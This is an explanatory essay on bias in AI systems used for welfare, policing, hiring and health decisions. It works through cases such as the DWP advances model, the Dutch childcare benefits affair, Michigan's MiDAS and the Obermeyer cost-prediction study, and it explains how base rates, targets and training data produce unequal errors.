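# Biased AI systems in consequential decisions: the harms of deployment and the case for explicit fairness analysis

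## What does it mean to call an AI system biased, and what is the argument for checking?

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unfairness in computer systems that score, sort or describe people. Most of these systems now use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such programs to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients who need extra care, and courts to estimate who will offend again. Employers and welfare offices use them too. A program's *deployment* is its use on real cases, including the settings, staff and consequences involved. A *consequential decision* is one that seriously affects a person's liberty, income, health, housing, education or standing.

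The concern goes back at least to 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, but it became a movement much later. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, says the movement is a little over a decade old and describes a coalition of civil rights groups, academics and journalists. In 2014 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt wrote *How big data is unfair* to challenge the belief that algorithms decide fairly because skin colour doesn't enter into their equations. Two years later the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the academic literature to the dispute that followed.

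### One claim, from form to consequence

Ana, a hypothetical benefit applicant, is 58. She moved to Leeds from Portugal some years ago and has just lost a cleaning job. She fills in the form truthfully, claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, and asking for an advance to cover her rent until the first regular payment.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine learning model on requests like hers, and Ana's example follows DWP's official record of the tool, the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP does not publish the real inputs or settings, so Ana's are made up. The model uses the age, address, rent, household and bank account on her form to compute a score, which is the estimated probability that her request is fraudulent, based on past requests and their outcomes. Ana scores 12%. Requests that score above a *threshold*, here 10%,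 go to a member of staff, so an employee reviews hers and asks for a tenancy agreement. If she had scored 9%, she would have received the money the same day. Ana rents a room from a friend's cousin and has nothing in writing, so the employee refuses the advance. She can ask again, and her main claim continues, but her rent is due on Friday.

Ana is a *false positive* because the model flagged her for fraud she didn't commit. Someone who invented a tenancy, scored 4% and got the money is a *false negative*. The first kind of error harms an honest applicant, the second loses public money, and changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Lowering it to 5% would catch more fraud but also stop more people like Ana, while raising it to 20% would stop fewer of them but miss more fraud.

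Suppose 1,000 people ask for advances and 50 of them are cheating. The *base rate* of fraud, the share of the group that has the trait, is 5%. The model flags 100 people, of whom 30 are cheats. It misses 20 of the 50 cheats, a false negative rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 70 of the 950 honest applicants, a false positive rate of about 7%. Those 70 people are also 70% of everyone flagged. When people argue about bias, often one side has the 7% in mind and the other the 70%. The low base rate also makes accuracy misleading, because this model is right about 910 of the 1,000 people, while one that flagged nobody would be right about 950.

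A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine such characteristics, including age and race. The Act defines race to include nationality, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not treat nationality as a protected characteristic.

Both Ana's age and her nationality would have counted against her in practice. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. It flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct only 0.58 times as often. If fraud is rare in both age groups,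 the model was about three times as likely to wrongly flag an honest applicant of Ana's age as an honest 40-year-old.

Even that may overstate the tool's accuracy, because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever a member of staff refuses the payment. It would count Ana, an honest applicant who was refused, as a caught fraud. The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. It pointed out that a human makes every decision and that flagged applicants typically wait one extra day, though that figure covers only applicants whom staff approve.

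Ana knows none of this. In Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 3,513 UK residents, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), only 18% had heard that AI helps assess welfare benefits. The employee who refuses her doesn't know either, because DWP mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen ones and tells staff neither the score nor where a referral came from. This guards against employees deferring to the model, but it also prevents them from spotting a pattern in its flags. An internal analysis in February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of it through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. For the 2025 assessment, DWP had enough data to test only one protected characteristic, age.

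Checking the list of inputs would not have revealed the pattern either. The IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported after a site visit that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This is compatible with the 2.27 figure, since other details on a form may correlate with nationality.

### Three meanings of one word

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, start from a neutral definition of bias as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Whether the model was biased against Ana therefore depends on the standard chosen, and at least three are in common use.

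*Statistical bias* is error that tends in one direction. A model that overestimates everyone's risk of fraud by three percentage points is biased in this sense, while a model whose errors are just as large but cancel out is not. This definition, which doesn't refer to groups of people, is the one machine learning students learn first. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research based a well-known 2017 lecture, "The Trouble with Bias", on the difference between this technical usage and the harms that worry the public, as Gizmodo reported at the time.

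*Unequal performance* means that a model makes more mistakes, or a different mix of mistakes, about one group than about another. Testers find it by computing error rates separately for each group. The DWP figures for older applicants are evidence of this kind of bias.

In its moral sense, bias means *unjust disadvantage*. Friedman and Nissenbaum use this sense when they call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. A system must meet both conditions to count as biased. A one-off glitch that denies somebody a loan is unfair, but it isn't bias because it happens only once. A program that regularly refuses credit to people who never pay their bills isn't biased either, because it has a fair reason to refuse them. A program that regularly marks down applicants with foreign-sounding surnames meets both conditions,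 because a surname is no reasonable ground for refusing credit.

Unequal performance across groups does not by itself prove unjust disadvantage. Suppose doctors want to predict an illness. Among younger patients, the available signs separate people well: half have a 10% chance of being ill and half have a 90% chance. Older patients have several complaints at once, so the same signs are less informative, and each patient has either a 40% or a 60% chance. The best possible guess is then wrong about one in ten younger patients and four in ten older patients. A better model could not close that gap using the same signs. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that when groups differ in their circumstances, even a model that computes the exact probability for every member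 of every group will usually perform unequally. They also warned that if the test data misrepresent the population, a comparison between groups can mislead in either direction.

Whether the older patients have a grievance depends on further facts, such as whether there was a better test that the hospital never bought, or whether the model only decides who gets a second, harmless scan. Fazelpour and Danks make the same point with a model that predicts which students will struggle. A university may disadvantage minority students if it uses the predictions to reject applicants, but may help them if it uses the same model to offer support.

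The absence of a racial gap also does not show that using a system is justified. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no such gap in COMPAS. Jailing people for crimes they might commit in the future would still need a justification, which equal error rates do not provide.

The meaning of "bias" shifts so easily that researchers regularly argue at cross purposes. The philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes the debate as acrimonious and full of equivocation. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* avoids the word when describing what its fairness-testing software does, and defines unfairness by the harm done to people, whatever the cause.

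### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly sort those harms using a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system denies people a good or puts a burden on them. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) explicitly includes burdens along with resources and opportunities. Examples of allocative harm include a refused loan, a fraud investigation and Ana's lost advance.

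*Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Such outputs can shape what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society, even if nobody immediately loses a job. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that definitions in this area are too loose for measurement, and they propose separating the system's behaviour from its effect. On their account, stereotyping treats the members of a group as all alike and different from everyone else, and erasure denies socially important differences, for instance by treating bisexuality as unreal. The harm is the effect such outputs have when they entrench a hierarchy between groups.

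One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. A hiring tool that associates leadership with men may keep a woman from getting an interview and also reinforce the stereotype. Consequential decisions distribute benefits and burdens, so the case for checking rests mainly on allocative harm, which is also easier to count.

### What an average can conceal

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 people with 95% accuracy, which means 50 mistakes, and that 100 of the people belong to a minority. The headline figure fits all three of these situations:

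| How the 50 mistakes fall | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 45 wrong (5%) | 5 wrong (5%) | 95% |
| Mostly on the minority | 18 wrong (2%) | 32 wrong (32%) | 95% |
| All on the minority | 0 wrong (0%) | 50 wrong (50%) | 95% |

In the middle row, the system is very accurate for the majority but wrong about nearly a third of the minority. In the bottom row, it is no more accurate for the minority than a coin toss. The overall error rate is a weighted average, nine tenths of the majority's rate plus one tenth of the minority's, so a high error rate for a small group has little effect on it. If a group made up one twentieth of the population, the system could be wrong about every member and still be 95% accurate overall, provided it was right about everyone else.

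Hardt used the same arithmetic in *How big data is unfair*, for a program that sorts real user names from fake ones. A 5% error rate might reflect the difficulty of the task, or it might mean that the program is wrong about half of all ethnic names and makes no mistakes on other names. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) makes the same argument about police face recognition, where a mistaken match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

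Comparing results by recorded traits such as race may still miss the largest disparities. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined models that detect enlarged hearts, using recorded traits and also searching the data for badly served subgroups. One subgroup found through this search had an accuracy gap of 26 percentage points. Black patients had the largest disparity among the recorded groups in that comparison, with accuracy 3 points below the average.

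### The argument for looking

The case for checking runs as follows.

1. A model trained for average accuracy can err unevenly between groups without the average showing it.
2. In some uses an error costs a person something grave.
3. Choices of data, target and threshold settle who bears the errors, whether or not anyone considers them.
4. Neither the deployer nor the person affected will usually notice unless someone looks.

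So whoever deploys a system in such a use must look.

The "target" in premise 3 is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It may differ from what the deployer cares about; for example, a refused advance is not necessarily a fraudulent one. To "look" means to carry out an *explicit fairness analysis*, a deliberate, recorded examination of how a system's errors and benefits fall on different groups in its intended use, and of whether that is justified. The conclusion requires only this analysis, not equal error rates, and a deployer who finds a gap may have good reason to keep the system. Premise 2 limits the duty to uses where a mistake does serious damage, which excludes most music recommendations.

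The conclusion that AI systems must be checked for bias also depends on a moral assumption, roughly that anyone who exposes other people to grave harm owes them a reasonable effort to find out who is harmed. Few people would reject that outright, though they may well disagree about how much effort is reasonable.

Premise 3 is the most disputed. Critics can grant that designers make choices and still deny that those choices explain much of the gap between groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes this disagreement precise by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores into parts due to the choice of inputs, the choice of outcome measure, and the training procedure, plus a remainder that reflects a real difference in the outcome. It calls this remainder structural disadvantage. If the remainder is most of the gap, unequal errors are due more to the state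 of society than to the deployer's choices, but if it is small, the deployer has been deciding, perhaps unknowingly, who bears the errors.

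## What harm have biased systems done in use?

The case for checking AI systems for bias depends on their errors seriously harming people in at least some uses. Almost every discussion cites the same few examples as proof, but they show different things. In some, people clearly lost money or liberty after a computer flagged them, but it is uncertain how far bias against a group was responsible. In others, a model's output measurably differed between groups, but nobody has identified a person harmed by the difference. The most famous example comes closest to providing evidence of both harm to individuals and a gap between groups.

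### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later recovers any amount it decides they were not entitled to. From 2013, the tax authority scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, as DutchNews reported in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand.

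If parents couldn't document part of their costs in that examination, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, not just the undocumented part. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't show that she had paid €300 of her own share could owe the full €10,000. If officials thought she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a normal payment plan. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

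The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children, NL Times reports in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The public learned of the false accusations in 2018 but didn't learn of the algorithm until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

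Compensation is still unfinished. By the end of 2025 the state had assessed nearly 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to official answers in the Tweede Kamer (Dutch lower house) paper *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, but only about €1.7 billion of that went to these payments. Courts had set the compensation office a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

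More than 20,000 parents have also applied for further damages. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027, but it conceded this autumn that the target was at risk, in a letter 1848.nl republished as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Some losses are hard to repay. In September, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) described a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. The state had promised to review every such removal but is not doing so for now. The district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children in a ruling published on 25 November, according to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

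The number of victims is in dispute. NRC, a Dutch newspaper, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the people compensated were not victims. According to NL Times's summary, the state had assumed that these parents never got a letter warning them that their allowance would stop, but its own mailing records showed that many did. The responsible minister rejected this in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. She also refused to reassess the files, though reassessing them is probably the only way to settle the dispute.

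Her letter also lists the five criteria for finding that officials had treated a parent with prejudice, which is one of the grounds for compensation:

- they stopped the allowance without an individual assessment;
- they demanded too wide a range of documents;
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- they noticed that information was missing and didn't ask for it;
- they cut or refused the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

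None of the five mentions nationality or a risk score. A recognised victim is therefore someone the tax authority treated badly, but not necessarily someone the model scored too high for being foreign. Accounts also differ about which system was to blame. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) connect the affair with a separate fraud register, which held notes on people's nationality, "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques, and they count 26,000 people wrongly accused.

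The evidence that group bias was present is very strong, because citizenship was an explicit input and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for using nationality in a discriminatory way. The evidence about the size of that bias is much weaker. Most of the accused had a migrant background, but that share doesn't measure the bias, because it also depends on who claimed the allowance and on investigations that began without any score.

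Bias probably did a good deal to determine who was investigated, but the size of the loss came mostly from the repayment rule, and from courts that for years gave parents no relief from it. If the model had not used citizenship as an input, the authority would have investigated a different mix of parents and ruined them just as badly. Most of the parents investigated under the biased model would have faced only a modest bill if the rule had required proportionate repayment.

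### Rotterdam's fraud score

The city of Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a model that would predict which welfare recipients were cheating. Van Schie and colleagues report that the model was trained on past fraud cases and used 315 variables. Some were intrusive, such as the length of a person's last romantic relationship, and some were caseworkers' impressions, such as how well the person could persuade others. The city used the scores to choose whom to investigate, and people who were investigated could lose their benefits.

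The city gave journalists the model, which governments rarely do, and accidentally included the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, could then run the model and see how the score changed with a person's details. Being a woman, a parent, young or weak in Dutch each raised the score, and the model rated a struggling migrant mother among the riskiest profiles. Experts whom Lighthouse consulted judged the model only marginally better than picking people at random.

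That last finding matters a lot for how to read the others. A city might try to defend uneven scrutiny by pointing to the fraud it catches, but a model that barely beats a lottery has little to offer in exchange. In Rotterdam the group bias was also visible in the choice of inputs, which included enrolment in a language course and several facts about motherhood. Van Schie and colleagues argue that a careful reading of the variables would have exposed the problem before launch. (This would not have worked for the British model that flagged Ana, where nationality was not an input.)

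Nobody has published how many people Rotterdam wrongly investigated because of the bias, or what they lost. Although the disparity is well measured, the harm to these people is a reasonable inference from the real investigations that followed the scores. It is also unclear whether the 2023 exposé ended the system. According to the Pulitzer Center account, it forced the city to suspend the model, but van Schie and colleagues give 2023 as the year of discontinuation in one place and 2021 as the last year of service in another. It is plausible that the city stopped using the model in 2021 and formally gave it up later.

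### Amazon's résumé screener

Amazon's hiring tool is an even clearer case of disparity without a known victim. Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team at the company had been building software since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

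Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to those words, but they had no guarantee that it wouldn't separate men from women in other ways. The program also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

Unnamed people familiar with Amazon's recruiting tool told Reuters that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is poor evidence of harm in use, although people often cite it that way, because nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of the tool. It is good evidence that a model can learn a preference from past hiring, and it shows that Amazon found the fault before relying on the tool.

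### Michigan's unemployment system

The harm in Michigan, by contrast, can be described fully without mentioning race, sex or age. The state falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, a figure repeated in the Pulitzer Center account.

The system, called MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It relied mostly on fixed rules rather than patterns learned from data. It compared what people said when they claimed benefits with the wages their employers reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. But employers reported wages by the quarter, and the program could spread them evenly over all thirteen weeks. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven. The program would calculate that she had earned $600 every week, including the seven for which she reported no pay.

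It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't answer within about ten days, the system found her guilty of fraud. The state could demand the benefits back along with a penalty of up to four times their value, so $2,000 in benefits could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. It collected the debt from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the money was taken, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

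Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year. It later reviewed the old cases. Of 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone, about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, about 10,000 (44%) were wrong. The state refunded roughly $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

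Bad data handling, a severe penalty and notices that didn't reach people caused the harm here. The error rate was much lower in cases where staff were involved, though those cases may have differed from the others in other ways, and 44% is still terrible. The errors may also have fallen more heavily on some groups, such as people without reliable internet access, but the three causes explain what went wrong even if they didn't.

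The Michigan case therefore shows a limit of treating fairness analysis as a comparison between groups. If 85% of the findings had been wrong in every group, a deployer who looked only for disparities could have approved the system. Any decent analysis would first have checked a sample of the people flagged to find out how many had done anything wrong, and a few hundred files would have been enough to reveal the fault. The case is strong evidence for examining errors and their consequences in use, but very little evidence that group bias is always the main thing to look for.

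### Arrests and stops after a face match

In a typical police search, face recognition software compares a suspect's photo with a database and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search can still return somebody who looks like him. A match is therefore only a lead, and the known wrongful arrests happened when police treated it as more than a lead.

Robert Williams was the first person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over a theft of watches and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled with him in 2024 and agreed not to make arrests based on a face match alone. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests had been linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*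 (2026). The Florida man, whose surname is Dillon, told police in 2023 that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. They disregarded his alibi because the software had matched his photo, and he was later cleared.

Other cases involving face recognition reached the courts this autumn. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than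 an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

These injuries are the best traced, because each has a named person, a date and a match that led to it, though some details are still allegations in a lawsuit. The role of group bias is harder to establish. Nearly all of the early American cases involved Black people. This could be because some algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces, as tests have found, but it could also be because the database contains a disproportionate number of Black people's photos or because police run more searches in cases with Black suspects. In most of these cases, the immediate failure was in the police work. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy already forbade using a match by itself to establish identity. If he is right, the detective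 ignored that policy.

British police also use live cameras, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge station after a false match. Officers held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. Thompson lost far less than Lipps did, but he had to prove to the police that he was not someone else when he had only been walking down a street. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in the High Court. According to a briefing by POST, the British parliament's science office, a search of stored photographs contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

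### Why a list of incidents can't give a rate

A list of more than a dozen wrongful arrests doesn't show how often the technology leads to one. Calculating that rate also requires the number of people to whom the error could have happened. The technology would be reckless to use if those arrests came from a thousand searches, but very reliable if they came from ten million.

POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, and that true alerts led to 962 arrests. About one alert in every 200 was therefore false. As a share of all faces scanned, false alerts were 0.0003%, which implies about three million faces. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the first rate, while the second is closer to a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged.

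According to the force's own report, eight of the ten people wrongly matched were Black, but this doesn't establish whether the cameras are biased. That number is disproportionate only if Black people made up a smaller share of everyone who walked past, but the system automatically deletes the images of people it doesn't match. Ten cases are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

Incident lists are also incomplete, and they miss some kinds of harm more than others. A person who is wrongly arrested knows that something has gone wrong and may find a lawyer, but a job applicant whom a program ranks 400th doesn't learn of the ranking. Arrests will therefore dominate any list even if hiring tools do more damage in total. Even an applicant who sues, as in the case against the hiring-software company Workday, initially knows only about their own rejections.

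An unrepresentative sample can also distort the apparent size of a disparity. Van Schie and colleagues cite a figure that 97% of 397 Dutch students accused of misusing their grants had a migrant background. But all 397 were clients of one group of lawyers, and students who suspect discrimination may be more likely to seek a lawyer. The figure was a good reason to investigate, and an official investigation later confirmed that the checks did discriminate, but it is a poor estimate of how large the problem was.

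A published rate can mislead too if there is nothing to compare it with. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened by one Danish welfare algorithm turned out not to be fraud, according to Fortune (2024). But if 3% of claimants were committing fraud, investigators who picked claimants at random would be wrong 97% of the time, and the algorithm would be finding fraud at more than three times their rate. The 90% still matters to the innocent people under investigation, and it may well be unacceptably high, but it isn't enough to determine whether the algorithm made things worse.

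Estimating the harm requires knowing, for each group, how many people the system scored, how many it flagged, how many of those had done nothing wrong, and how many real cases it missed. It also requires knowing how the mistakes affected people and what would have happened without the system. Usually only deployers can collect all this, and they seldom do. Researchers who studied an American health-care algorithm could measure its bias because they had both the scores and the later health records of a whole population of patients. When Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check, it compared the model with human judgement and found that its caseworkers were unfair as well, in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model's mistakes more often affected men and foreigners.

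## How does a model come to err more against some groups when nobody intends it?

Suppose a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with the records of more women who had heart attacks, and its results for women improve. A colleague trains another model to pick laboratory technicians, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely recommends women. He also adds more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because the ratings in the added records are unfair to women too.

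Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use these two cases to show why "biased data" is a poor diagnosis. The heart attack model lacked examples, while the hiring model learned from a bad measure of ability, so more data could help only the heart attack model. Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, six of which arise while people are building and testing a model:

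- *Historical bias* comes from data that describe the world accurately when the world itself is unfair. For example, programs that learn the meanings of words from large collections of text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
- *Representation bias* comes from having too few examples of some of the people a model will be used on. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used training set, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan.
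- *Measurement bias* occurs when the recorded quantity is a worse stand-in for the real one in some groups. COMPAS, the American reoffending score, relies on arrests as a measure of crime, but police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely and so record more of the crime there.
- *Aggregation bias* comes from applying one rule to groups for whom the same input means different things. General-purpose software can mistake a young Chicagoan's post for a threat when it is really a lyric by a local rapper.
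- *Learning bias* comes from the training method. When engineers shrink a model so that it runs on less memory, it tends to keep what it learned about common cases and lose accuracy on rare ones.
- *Evaluation bias* comes from testing a model on the wrong people. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard collections of test faces, so a program could fail on most of them and still score well.

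The seventh source, deployment bias, arises when people use a model differently from how its developers intended.

Ordinary training can produce a gap in error rates without any prejudice. Suppose a hospital has records of 900 men and 100 women, and trains a model that can use only one warning sign. If the model uses chest pain, it errs on 5% of the men and 40% of the women, which makes 45 + 40 = 85 mistakes. If it uses nausea, it errs on 40% of the men and 5% of the women, which makes 360 + 5 = 365 mistakes. Training selects the rule with the fewest total mistakes, so the model uses chest pain, and its error rate is eight times as high for women as for men.

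Collecting more records of women would not fix this model. With 500 men and 500 women, it would make 225 mistakes whichever sign it used, and it would do badly on one sex. The only good solution is a model that uses chest pain for men and nausea for women, which would make 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients but would need each patient's sex as an input.

### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known demonstration of unequal performance, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but some misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women.

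The companies named in *Gender Shades* responded, and had substantially narrowed their gaps when researchers repeated the test in 2019, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). But *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reported that programs still guessed women's sex less accurately than men's within the same region. On photographs of cricketers from richer countries, the gap between men and women in commercial programs ranged from nearly 3 percentage points for Microsoft's to nearly 10 for Face++, a Chinese product.

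Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, so these figures don't measure the risk of a wrongful arrest. NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, and many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests the training data were a major cause, though NIST could not confirm this without access to those data.

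### Choosing what to predict

An employer who wants software to find good employees must first define "good" as something a computer can measure, such as high sales, favourable reviews or staying for at least two years. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each version may favour different groups. A company that chooses length of service, for example, may end up avoiding people who are likely to leave work to look after relatives.

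*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a legal analysis of how data-driven hiring can discriminate by accident, starts with this choice of target. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had given the same account to the American employment discrimination agency. After choosing a target, the employer supplies examples of past decisions. If those decisions were prejudiced, the software will learn the prejudice, as Amazon's résumé screener did.

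The employer must also decide how much to find out about each applicant. The name of an applicant's university is free to obtain but reveals little about their skills. It reveals even less for groups whose members attend famous universities less often, because many of their able candidates went elsewhere. More detailed information would identify those candidates, but it costs money. An employer with no ill will can therefore save money by using a method that is less accurate for some groups. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether the saving can justify the lower accuracy.

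They also consider employers who would deliberately use software to hide discrimination. They think this is possible but less worrying than accidental discrimination, because discrimination in hiring is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer gains little from such a complicated way of hiding it.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for patients at a large teaching hospital, along with the patients' later health records.

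The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It used these to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Predicting cost was a reasonable idea. Insurers record it precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and the program was partly meant to save money. Other companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies also predicted cost. But an illness adds to a patient's costs only if somebody treats it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get transport, time off work or childcare.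 Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to evidence that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

The researchers first compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with the cost of their care. On this test the algorithm looked fair. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, it cost $35,541 and $34,059.

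They then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses that no doctor has found, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

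The algorithm under-selected Black patients, though a simple count of who got in would not have shown it. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the algorithm appeared to favour them, but they were sicker, which justified an even larger share.

To estimate that share, the researchers simulated replacing a relatively healthy white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the next patients in line were equally sick. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could get that result just by changing the algorithm's target, although the study's abstract describes it as the effect of remedying the disparity. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict. It also exchanged only white patients for Black ones, so very sick white patients with low scores stayed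 out.

A separate experiment gives a better idea of what a different target can achieve. It compared three new models that were trained in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
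|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

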